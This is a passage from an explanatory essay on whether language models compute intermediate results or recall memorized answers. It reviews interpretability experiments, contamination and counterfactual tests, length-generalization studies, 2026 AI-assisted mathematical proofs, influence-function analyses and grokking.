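On longer questions, the final answer can become readable before the bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 5 on average, at the last token of the name in the question, and the answer around layer 10, at the end of the question. For four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

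A result in layer 5 can't affect layer 4, so in cases that match this average, the early trace of the answer didn't come from the representation of the bridge entity that Patchscopes found. Liu and colleagues compare the early trace to an intuition. They suggest that the lower layers recall many facts related to the whole question at once, and that attention in the upper layers then selects the answer.

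The early trace might still have little influence on the final answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by copying in hidden states from runs with a garbled name. In GPT-J, garbling the lower layers at the end of the question did more harm than garbling them at the name. In Llama 3, the stronger model, garbling them at the end of the question did much less harm. Llama 3 may therefore have relied mainly on facts it looked up from the name, even though the final answer was readable early. Patchscopes is also noisy in the lowest layers, where the model may describe something that isn't in the hidden state.

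### Adding with partial rules

Finding intermediate results in arithmetic can be harder than it seems, because a network may not use the familiar ones from column addition. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another combined the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

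Neither rule alone is enough to add two numbers, and neither involves carrying a 1, as schoolchildren learn to do. "Ends in 5" still fits the definition of a nontrivial intermediate result quite well, though a critic might call the rules a collection of tricks. Many sums lead to it, including 36 + 59 and 47 + 28, and it leads to different answers depending on the estimated size. The model should therefore answer 94 if a researcher changes "ends in 5" to "ends in 4" and leaves the estimate at 92.

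The storage condition gives less support, because a language model could easily store the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But if the swap works, the model computed this sum from partial results. Testing whether it also has a general method for addition requires longer numbers.

A model's errors can also reveal that it uses only a partial rule. Pan and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues (2025) on models that solve arithmetic problems without writing steps. The models often treated operations as if their order didn't matter, which is true of addition but not of subtraction. They did well when problems followed a fixed template, but their accuracy collapsed when the statements came in random order. Such a model may well compute intermediate results, but it doesn't follow the procedure that its correct answers suggest.

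### Continuous chains that leave out steps

Coconut and CODI have more room for intermediate results, because they add a series of vectors between the question and the answer. One might expect each vector to hold one step. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this on a small CODI model with three layers and six added vectors. The task starts with the first number in a list. At each step, the model multiplies the current result by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50:

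*s*₁ = *x*₁, and *s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1 (remainder after dividing by 50)

For the list 6, 9, 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, the intermediate result. The second step uses that 5 to get the answer, 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

Liang and Pan found this intermediate result at all six vectors using the logit lens, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. They then changed the second number in the list, so that the model computed a wrong result, and copied in states from the correct run one position at a time. Copying the state at the marker just before the first vector could restore every answer. Copying restored about 80 percent of answers at the first vector and about 70 percent in the earlier layers of the second. It restored none at later vectors, even though the intermediate result was still readable there.

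In three-step problems, the model still formed both intermediate results. In problems with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results before the answer, even when there were 31 steps. Varying the number of added vectors between one and 20 didn't produce a more complete sequence of intermediate results.

This is partly because the task doesn't always need the earlier results. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 gives only five possible values: 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Ten different earlier results lead to each of them, so the step destroys most of the information about what came before. In general, if *d* is the largest number that divides both the multiplier and 50, *d* earlier results lead to each new one.

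Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 destroy some information in this way. A model can therefore often predict the answer from the last few numbers and a rough summary of the rest. Dividing by 41 removes this advantage because 41 is prime, so no multiplier from 1 to 40 merges any results and the answer depends on the whole list. With 41, accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable on longer problems.

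A missing intermediate result may therefore mean that the model failed to carry out a step, or that the step made little difference to the answer. To test for a full sequence of steps, researchers need problems in which every step matters, and this small model mostly failed on those.

Li and colleagues also measured how setting a single vector to zero in larger Coconut and CODI models affected later vectors. In models that wrote out their steps, changing one step mainly affected the next. In Coconut and CODI, the effects often skipped several vectors, and in Coconut they tended to run from early vectors directly to the last. Six vectors therefore don't necessarily correspond to six consecutive steps.

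The correct answer also tended to become readable earlier on commonsense questions than on school maths problems. If the model could solve a commonsense question, the answer was usually readable within the first few vectors, while on maths problems more answers became readable up to the sixth vector. This fits the results for written chains, which also seem to matter more when the problem requires calculation.

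### Misleading interventions

Some experiments fail because the researcher looks for the wrong intermediate result. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's task of adding 10 to 699 and doubling the sum, the expected intermediate result is 709. But a model can also double 699 to get 1,398 and then add 20. A researcher looking only for 709 would conclude that this model had skipped a step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both numbers and found that the traces differed between this task and a version that adds 100. Similarly, a search for the carried 1 in 36 + 59 would miss the last digit and the estimate of the sum.

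A patch can also transfer more than the researcher intended. In another experiment, Khandelwal and Pavlick took a state from a question asking for the German translation of one word's opposite and copied it into a question asking for the Spanish translation of another word's opposite. If the state held only the English opposite, the model should have moved towards the Spanish translation of that opposite. On their measure, that translation gained 0.20, but the German translation gained 0.24, so the state apparently also carried something about German. The second question's original answer lost 0.95, so the patch disrupted the old answer much more than it promoted the predicted one.

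When a model carries a result along parallel routes, testing one route can miss that the model uses the result. Removing one of two copies may change nothing, and restoring only one changes nothing if the network needs both. This may be why Liang and Pan's patches had no effect at the later vectors. When they blocked the answer position from reading any of the vectors or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. Letting it read any one of the first four vectors again recovered most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors could supply the intermediate result, even though patching them individually had restored nothing. The fifth and sixth couldn't, so they are a better example of information that is readable but unused.

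Finally, an intervention can put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative values, although features are never negative in normal use. They also needed stronger interventions to replace Texas with places that aren't US states. The stronger the intervention, the less the result reveals about an ordinary run. Setting a whole vector to zero raises the same concern. Copying states from real runs is safer, but the combination can still be unnatural, as when a network processes the word "Dallas" while its hidden states represent California.

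One useful check is a swap that shouldn't change the answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced the state for a bridge entity with a state for the same entity, taken from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer. Early in training it often didn't, because its representation of an entity depended on which fact it came from. At that stage, if swapping in a different entity had changed the answer, that would have been weak evidence that the model was using the bridge entity.

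## Checking that the answer was not memorized

A researcher needs a model's weights to swap one hidden state for another, and for most leading models only the company that built them has the weights. Everyone else has to judge from questions and answers, but they can still rule out a memorized answer by asking a question whose answer the model can't have stored.

How hard it is to rule out memorization depends on what the model saw in training. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In test-data contamination, the training data contained the test question or a near copy, so the model may recall the answer. In task contamination, the model trained on other questions of the same type. For example, GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. A model that trained only on the training questions has had a lot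 of practice with this type of problem, but one that trained on the test questions may have memorized their answers.

Nwadike and colleagues think enough practice turns reasoning into comprehension. The definition by intermediate computation is more lenient, because someone who has used a procedure ten thousand times still has to carry it out. Under that definition, task contamination matters mainly when it teaches a model a shortcut that works for the whole type of problem.

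### Searching the training data and writing new questions

If a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for the test questions and answers. Yang and colleagues used this kind of search to drop every two-hop question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document. A search for exact wording will miss translations and reworded versions, such as the same problem with apples in place of pencils. A match doesn't prove memorization either, because models don't memorize everything in their training data. Outsiders can't run these searches on most commercial models because the training data isn't public.

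The alternative is to write questions after training has ended, or to draw them at random from a very large range, as Wei and colleagues did with their two-word names. GSM1K, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, takes the first approach. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that GSM1K's makers haven't released it. Secrecy keeps the questions out of future training data but also stops other researchers from using them.

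If a model scores as well on new questions as on old ones, stored answers can't explain its score. A lower score is harder to interpret, since the new questions may be slightly more difficult. Changing the details of the old questions is one way to limit this problem.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They also set conditions on what could fill the blanks, so that the answers stayed sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them.

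Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B and larger for several small models, including Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reasonably suggest contamination as one explanation. But the 21 models aren't independent evidence, because they were all tested on the same questions. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, most models would score a little lower on the new versions, although the researchers tried to prevent this by using similar ranges. The difference between changing names and changing numbers is also ambiguous, because only new numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

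They also take the variation between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and those of Phi-3.5-mini about 15. I don't think this shows much. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem, whichever names and numbers it gets. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

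or four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Ordinary slips are enough to produce the variation.

Failing on some versions of a problem is, if anything, evidence that the model didn't memorize the answers. If a program has just generated 50 versions and the model solves 40 of them, it can't have memorized those 40 answers. It must have some general but unreliable way of solving the problem.

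### An irrelevant clause

In a second test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but makes no difference to the answer. For example, a question might read: "Tom picks 30 apples on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, but four of Tuesday's apples are small. How many apples does he have?" Accuracy fell in all the leading models they tested, by up to 65 percent. Putting several solved examples of the same question in the prompt didn't help much, and neither did examples with similar distractions. The researchers conclude that the models were imitating solutions from their training data, where a problem usually contains only the information needed to solve it.

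Knowing which wrong answers the models gave would help distinguish memorization from computation. A model that had memorized the solution to the original apple problem would still output 50, whereas one that outputs 46 has subtracted the four small apples mentioned in the new clause. That model has computed something from the question, though it wrongly treated the clause as relevant. The drop is therefore good evidence that these models lacked the invariance Højer asks for, but much weaker evidence that they computed nothing.

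People make mistakes like this too. A child might reasonably think the teacher mentioned the small apples for a reason. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes several weaknesses that models share with people, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed and more trouble with unfamiliar content. Anyone who uses the drop to distinguish models from people should give people the same questions.

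These were 2024 models, up to GPT-4o and o1-preview. GPT-6 Astra's results on competition problems suggest that the best models no longer have difficulty with plain school arithmetic, but they don't show how adding an irrelevant clause to a problem would affect the models' answers.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A model can still use a familiar procedure when only the numbers in a question change. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the procedure's rules instead. They describe a task as a function *f*𝓌(*x*), where *x* is the question and *w* is the set of conditions under which someone answers it. Most tests for memorization change *x*, but Wu and colleagues changed *w* in eleven tasks and tested four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest.

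For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. In the right column, 7 + 5 is one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. A model that answers 62 to the base-9 problem has used the more familiar base-10 rule.

The model might also have misunderstood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each task with a much simpler question that tests whether the model has understood the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 28, for example, is 30.

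| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check that the model understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next number |
| Predicting what a program does | The first item in a list is number 0 | The first item is number 1 | Pick items from a short list |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops trade places | Say where those pieces start |
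| Placing the fingers for a guitar chord | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first notes on each string |

The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, with or without a written chain of thought. In arithmetic, some fell from nearly perfect accuracy to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop in accuracy. But on most tasks the models did better than chance under the altered rules, and models that were good at the usual version of a task tended to be good at the altered version. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

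How well these models followed an altered rule depended on how common the rule was. All four models did better at addition in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closest to base 10. Bases 8 and 16 appear more often in text because programmers use them. This difference is hard to explain if the models had simply learned what addition is and applied it. Similarly, GPT-4 did best with the one altered guitar tuning that is popular among guitarists.

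Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in base 9 but didn't close it. In logic problems, where the answer should depend only on what follows from the premises, models were right more often when more of the premises were true in the real world.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had to hurry, but would manage with enough time. They add that their set-up may not have given the models an equivalent of enough time. Some altered tasks may also be harder for anyone. For example, a musician asked for the seventh note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may first find the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step.

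A drop under altered rules shows that part of a model's skill was specific to the familiar version. It doesn't show that the model was looking up answers, because it may have computed them with a procedure that works only in base ten, such as carrying at ten. The scores date from early 2023, and today's models do far better with unfamiliar rules, at least in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Making the problem longer

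Longer problems, like the longer names in Wei and colleagues' experiment, can show whether a model has a general procedure. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list.

Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which every intermediate result is a point and arrows show which results it depends on. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. The person then works out 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The longest path runs from the digits through 63, 6 and 34 to 343, which is four steps. Dziri and colleagues call this length the reasoning depth, and it is the serial depth of this method of multiplying.

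GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. People often cite this as proof that the model wasn't multiplying. But a system that does multiply will also fail more often on longer problems if it sometimes slips. If each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others, and nothing corrects the errors, then:

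probability that *n* steps are all right = (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

Suppose that multiplying two three-digit numbers takes about 30 small operations. A system that gets each operation right a little over 98 percent of the time would get about 59 percent of the answers right. Dziri and colleagues prove results of this kind and present them as a limit on transformers. As they note, the results apply to any system that estimates each step with some error. That includes a tired person multiplying by hand.

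A steep fall in accuracy would be better evidence, because under the formula slips produce only a gradual decline. If a system gets 99 percent of 30-step problems right, it should get about 98 percent of 60-step problems right. When Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on worked multiplications, it was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed entirely on problems with wider or deeper graphs. That fall is too steep to be explained by slips. Stored answers don't explain the success on familiar sizes either, because the test problems weren't in that training data. GPT-3 seems to have learned a way of multiplying that worked only for certain sizes.

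Dziri and colleagues had chosen this training data, so they could search it for pieces of each test problem's graph, such as the steps that lead to one intermediate result, as well as for whole questions. These pieces had appeared in training significantly more often when the model's answer was correct than when it was wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was matching familiar pieces instead of applying a general rule. But this is a correlation, and a model that did apply a general rule would also be more reliable on steps that appeared often in its training data.

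They also found that models learned partial rules. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right and still get the others wrong.

Dziri and colleagues also found that when the network multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from the training data, 82.3 percent of its correct answers followed written work with at least one error. They read this as a sign of memorization, reasoning that the original training text probably contained many products without the steps. But there are 810,000 such multiplications, and ordinary text seems unlikely to cover most of them. The network may have worked out some products in its hidden states while it wrote faulty steps. The written work shows only that these answers didn't depend on every step being right.

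The same caution applies to one of Wu and colleagues' results. When they gave GPT-4 longer sums, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, and they attributed this to memorized sums. But the gap could widen even if the model had memorized no sums. If it got 1 percent of digits wrong in base 10 and 10 percent wrong in base 9, it would get 98 and 81 percent of two-digit sums right, and 96 and 66 percent of four-digit sums.

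### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the length test to models trained to write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* used four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Past a certain size, accuracy on each puzzle fell to zero. Near that point, the models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference to accuracy.

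A reply by Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected to the scoring. The models had to list every move, and the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that would need more than 300,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but the models were still scored as failing those versions. When asked instead for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, the models could write one.

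The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and those results should be thrown out. Output limits explain less of the failure, because models were already failing at around ten discs, where the full solution of 1,023 moves would fit comfortably within the limit. Asking for a program that solves the puzzle instead of the moves is a weaker test for memorization. Programming textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi as an exercise for decades, so a model could recite the program, but it's much less likely to have memorized a thousand moves in a row.

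The Apple paper's comparison of two short puzzles is more useful for checking whether answers were memorized. Models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had rarely seen river crossings of that size. If so, familiarity mattered more than the number of moves. But a river crossing also requires the player to look ahead, whereas the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple pattern.

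Neither side showed that the models weren't computing. A model that makes dozens of legal moves in the right order has to keep track of where the discs are, or follow a rule that serves the same purpose, even if it later makes mistakes.

### Answers that nobody had

The most convincing way to rule out a memorized answer is to ask a question that no one has answered. AI systems have repeatedly answered such questions in 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November.

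The most famous of them is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly one half. These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers and issued a joint statement the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it: "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct."

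Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that only answered "true" would have shown nothing. But the model couldn't have recalled its proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* does report, though, that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared a 900-page draft of a proof, written without AI, with colleagues months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the draft as a distinct approach that is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready. Even if the draft had reached the training data, it wouldn't have contained a finished proof, or this one.

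That rules out a stored answer in this case. It is also very strong evidence that a great deal of intermediate computation took place. An earlier result from 2026, Claude's proof that more than two-thirds of the zeros in question have a real part of one half, gives some idea of what such work involves. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed along the way and had 60 other copies of itself vet the approaches. Dropping one idea because of the results and moving on to another fits even Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition of reasoning as search.

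It's less clear who or what did the computing. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided the work to a suitable analogue of that setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Among other contributions, Claude suggested how long a certain chain of constructions should be. Their work produced more than 250,000 pages. The intermediate results therefore passed through a person, a model's hidden states, a huge amount of text and probably many runs of a proof checker. The finished proof doesn't show how much of the work took place in each, and it isn't evidence about whether the same model computes or recalls the name of Stevie Wonder's mother.

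A new proof can also consist largely of known ideas. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, which settled a related problem in a different setting. In October, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists Lean versions of that proof that outsiders have since written. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the October proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but hadn't put together. His first impression was that the November proof's ingredients were completely different.

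*Proof Perplexity* (2026) measures how far a proof goes beyond what was already known. It tests whether a search of limited length could recover each step from a library of known results and the steps before it. The harder a step is to find this way, the more it adds. The paper applies this test to the finished Lean version of Claude's two-thirds result, because nobody can rerun Claude's original search step by step. The scores therefore describe the proof and not the process that found it, so Claude might have learned even a surprising step from a paper outside the library.

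## Whether retrieval and reasoning are two kinds of process

Claude can't have stored the finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but many of the proof's steps may have been familiar. Mathematicians reuse lemmas, tricks and standard ways of setting up an argument, and a model learns these from text. A sceptic can therefore accept that the proof was new and still say that Claude only retrieved one familiar pattern after another. Tests for memorized answers don't address this objection, because they only rule out retrieval of the whole answer.

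### The case that it is all retrieval

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a model to calculate (7 − 4) × 7. It wrote that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 × 7 = 21. Most adults would remember both results without working them out, and the model may have done the same. If so, each step was a lookup, even though the final answer depended on the 3 from the first step.

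The model may also have recalled the procedure, since the rule about doing brackets first is in school textbooks. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that collects procedures from earlier solutions in a separate store and looks up relevant ones for a model while the model works on a new problem. This improved the performance of several open models in maths, science and coding. A model trained on the same solutions could plausibly hold similar procedures in its weights.

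Even naming the capital of France depends on intermediate states in the network, so we cannot distinguish retrieval from reasoning by saying that retrieval involves no computation.

Finally, practice turns reasoning into retrieval. A child first works out 6 × 7 by adding sevens and gradually comes to remember that it is 42. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen ten thousand similar problems to a person with "muscle memory".

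The last two points are weaker than they look. Retrieval can be one kind of computation among several, and the two extremes of a gradual change can still be very different. The argument about steps and procedures is more serious, because it seems to apply to even the most impressive chain of thought.

### What recalled steps can add up to

The best reply comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine works by looking things up in a finite table. At each step it finds the entry for its current state, *q*, and the symbol it is reading, *a*:

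*δ*(*q*, *a*) = (*q*′, *a*′, *d*)

Each entry in a Turing machine's table gives the machine's next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Every step is a lookup, yet with a suitable table and enough tape the machine can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Garrison (2024) argues in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?* that simple operations can produce complex computation when combined with memory. A simple unit that checks whether a number is above zero can only output yes or no. If it can also store and reread its earlier results, it can count, and counting is a building block for longer programs. Garrison proves that any system can imitate a Turing machine if it can keep updating a state and reliably consult its earlier states. The proof shows that a process made entirely of recalled steps can carry out any computation, though it doesn't show that language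 models compute this way, because they have limited context and make mistakes.

A sceptic who still calls such a process retrieval has to say the same about every computer program. This use of the word is consistent, but it does not distinguish language models from other programs.

Combining recalled steps can also produce answers that nobody stored. For example, the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (5, 15) is (15 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 4. If the coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 99, about 50,000 remembered subtractions and divisions would be enough to answer 99 million such questions.

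A list covers only its entries, so one way to tell whether a model has learned more than a list is to ask whether what it learned extends to cases it has never seen. This is more useful than requiring a procedure to cover unlimited inputs, as some people do. The slope formula meets that requirement, but no network can apply it to numbers of any length. GPT-3 learned to multiply numbers of the sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones, but it would be odd to call what it learned a list.

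### Which documents influence an answer

If answering a factual question and working through a calculation are different kinds of process, they may depend on training data in different ways. Ruis and colleagues tested this on two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution to a linear equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

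The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive. An approximation is:

influence of document *d* = −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

*L*(*d*) is the model's error on the document, and *f* measures how probable the model finds its own answer. ∇ means the rate of change as the weights change, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. The formula estimates how the model's weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change *f*. To check the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

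For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For reasoning questions, they contained the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained the result of a step but weren't among the most influential, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

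The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. Code or mathematics for finding a slope, such as a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, although some of the overlap came from the way the steps were formatted.

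Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach is unlike retrieval. They acknowledge that they examined only a sample of the data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it, but they consider this unlikely for such simple sums. A bigger problem is that so many documents imply that 7 − 4 = 3 that each one may have little influence, even if the model has memorized the result. The evidence against retrieval is therefore stronger for the slope procedure than for the individual subtractions.

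The study does not rule out the possibility that the models retrieved the procedure. But the two kinds of answer do seem to depend on different training documents, one on documents that state the answer and the other on documents that help with a whole class of questions.

That study examined existing models, so a follow-up controlled what the models learned. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), including Ruis, generated short Python programs that turn one whole number into another. They first trained models on the code of 100 programs along with examples of running them. They then trained the models on only the code of 100 other programs and asked for those programs' outputs. Qwen3-14B got 37 percent right, compared with none without the training.

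The models could also sometimes run one program on the output of another, even though they had learned the two separately. GPT-4o managed some of these combinations without writing any steps, while the smaller models needed to write the steps out. In all these tests, the models were less reliable than when the code was in the prompt. But the training data contained no outputs of these programs to recall, so the models must have stored a description of a procedure and later carried it out.

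### One network, first a list and then a rule

A single network can also rely first on stored answers and later on a general rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96. There, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is the same as 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no digits to work with.

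The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of these right, but its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000. That accuracy then rose, in a delayed jump called grokking, and was almost perfect by about step 1,000,000.

The network gave the same answers to the training questions before and after the jump, so those answers alone couldn't show that anything had changed. Its 400,000 or so weights had room to store the whole table, which takes roughly 61,000 bits, but it still learned something more general.

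Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest that two mechanisms compete inside the network. One memorizes the training examples and develops quickly. The other follows a general rule and develops slowly. Training often penalizes large weights:

total loss = prediction error + *α* × ½‖*θ*‖²

where ‖*θ*‖ is the overall size of the weights and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Every new example makes the memorizing mechanism more costly, but the rule already covers it. Above a critical number of examples, the rule produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the other mechanism.

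Varma and colleagues drew four new predictions from this theory, and their experiments confirmed all of them. Two concerned behaviour that they believed nobody had reported before. The first is that a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough set of examples. The second is that, near the critical number, the two mechanisms can end up about equally strong, and the network then gets only some of the unseen questions right, 83 percent in one case. The theory is incomplete, however, because Power and colleagues produced their most dramatic example without the penalty.

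Grokking isn't inevitable either. Some of Power and colleagues' networks never got beyond memorizing, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a model that still got none of 40 unseen sums right after 1.5 million training steps. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, with images, language and molecules. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes a similar change in large language models as "smarter memorization", in which a model encodes its examples more efficiently by finding knowledge they share.

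Grokking is probably the clearest evidence that a stored list and a general rule are different things inside a network, because only the rule helps with questions outside the training data. It doesn't settle whether applying the rule counts as reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues classify grokking as comprehension, since the network does no step-by-step search. To show that it is reasoning under the definition by intermediate computation, a researcher would have to find an intermediate result in the network and change it. When the list and the rule both contribute to an answer, there may be no single process that produces it.

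### A direction for reasoning, or for maths questions?

If models switch between recall and reasoning, the switch might be visible in their hidden states. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this switch in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model began its answer, and subtracted the average state for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions. The difference, *r*, separated the two kinds of question in several subjects and in both English and Chinese.

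The questions were spread along *r* rather than falling into two neat clusters. GPT-4o had rated some of them on a scale from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning, and questions with higher ratings tended to have hidden states further along *r*. The rank correlation was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B. Programming tasks, which seem to need both abilities, fell near the middle.

Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of *r* to the hidden states while the models worked:

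*h*′ = *h* + *αr*

They used a positive *α* for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall questions, and tuned its size on separate examples. Gemma 2 9B's score on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, rose from 29.2 to 44.7 percent. Most other gains were smaller. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 49.0 to 53.1 percent on GSM8K and from 33.4 to 35.6 percent on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

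The direction affects how well models do, but that doesn't show that it tracks the process behind an answer. The researchers sorted the questions by dataset or by GPT-4o's rating, without checking how the models answered them. A maths problem counted as reasoning even if the model had memorized the solution. In one example, the model had to say how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, and it wrongly divided the speed by four. When the researchers pushed it towards recall, it correctly explained that the speed depends on the medium and not on the frequency. Many people would call the corrected answer better reasoning.

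Another experiment further supports the idea that the direction tracks a process. Suppressing the direction hurt performance more on Mirzadeh and colleagues' new versions of GSM8K problems than on the originals, and mild suppression slightly improved scores on the originals. We would expect this if the models partly remembered the original problems. But the new versions may also be a little harder, so anything that weakens a model could hurt performance on them more.

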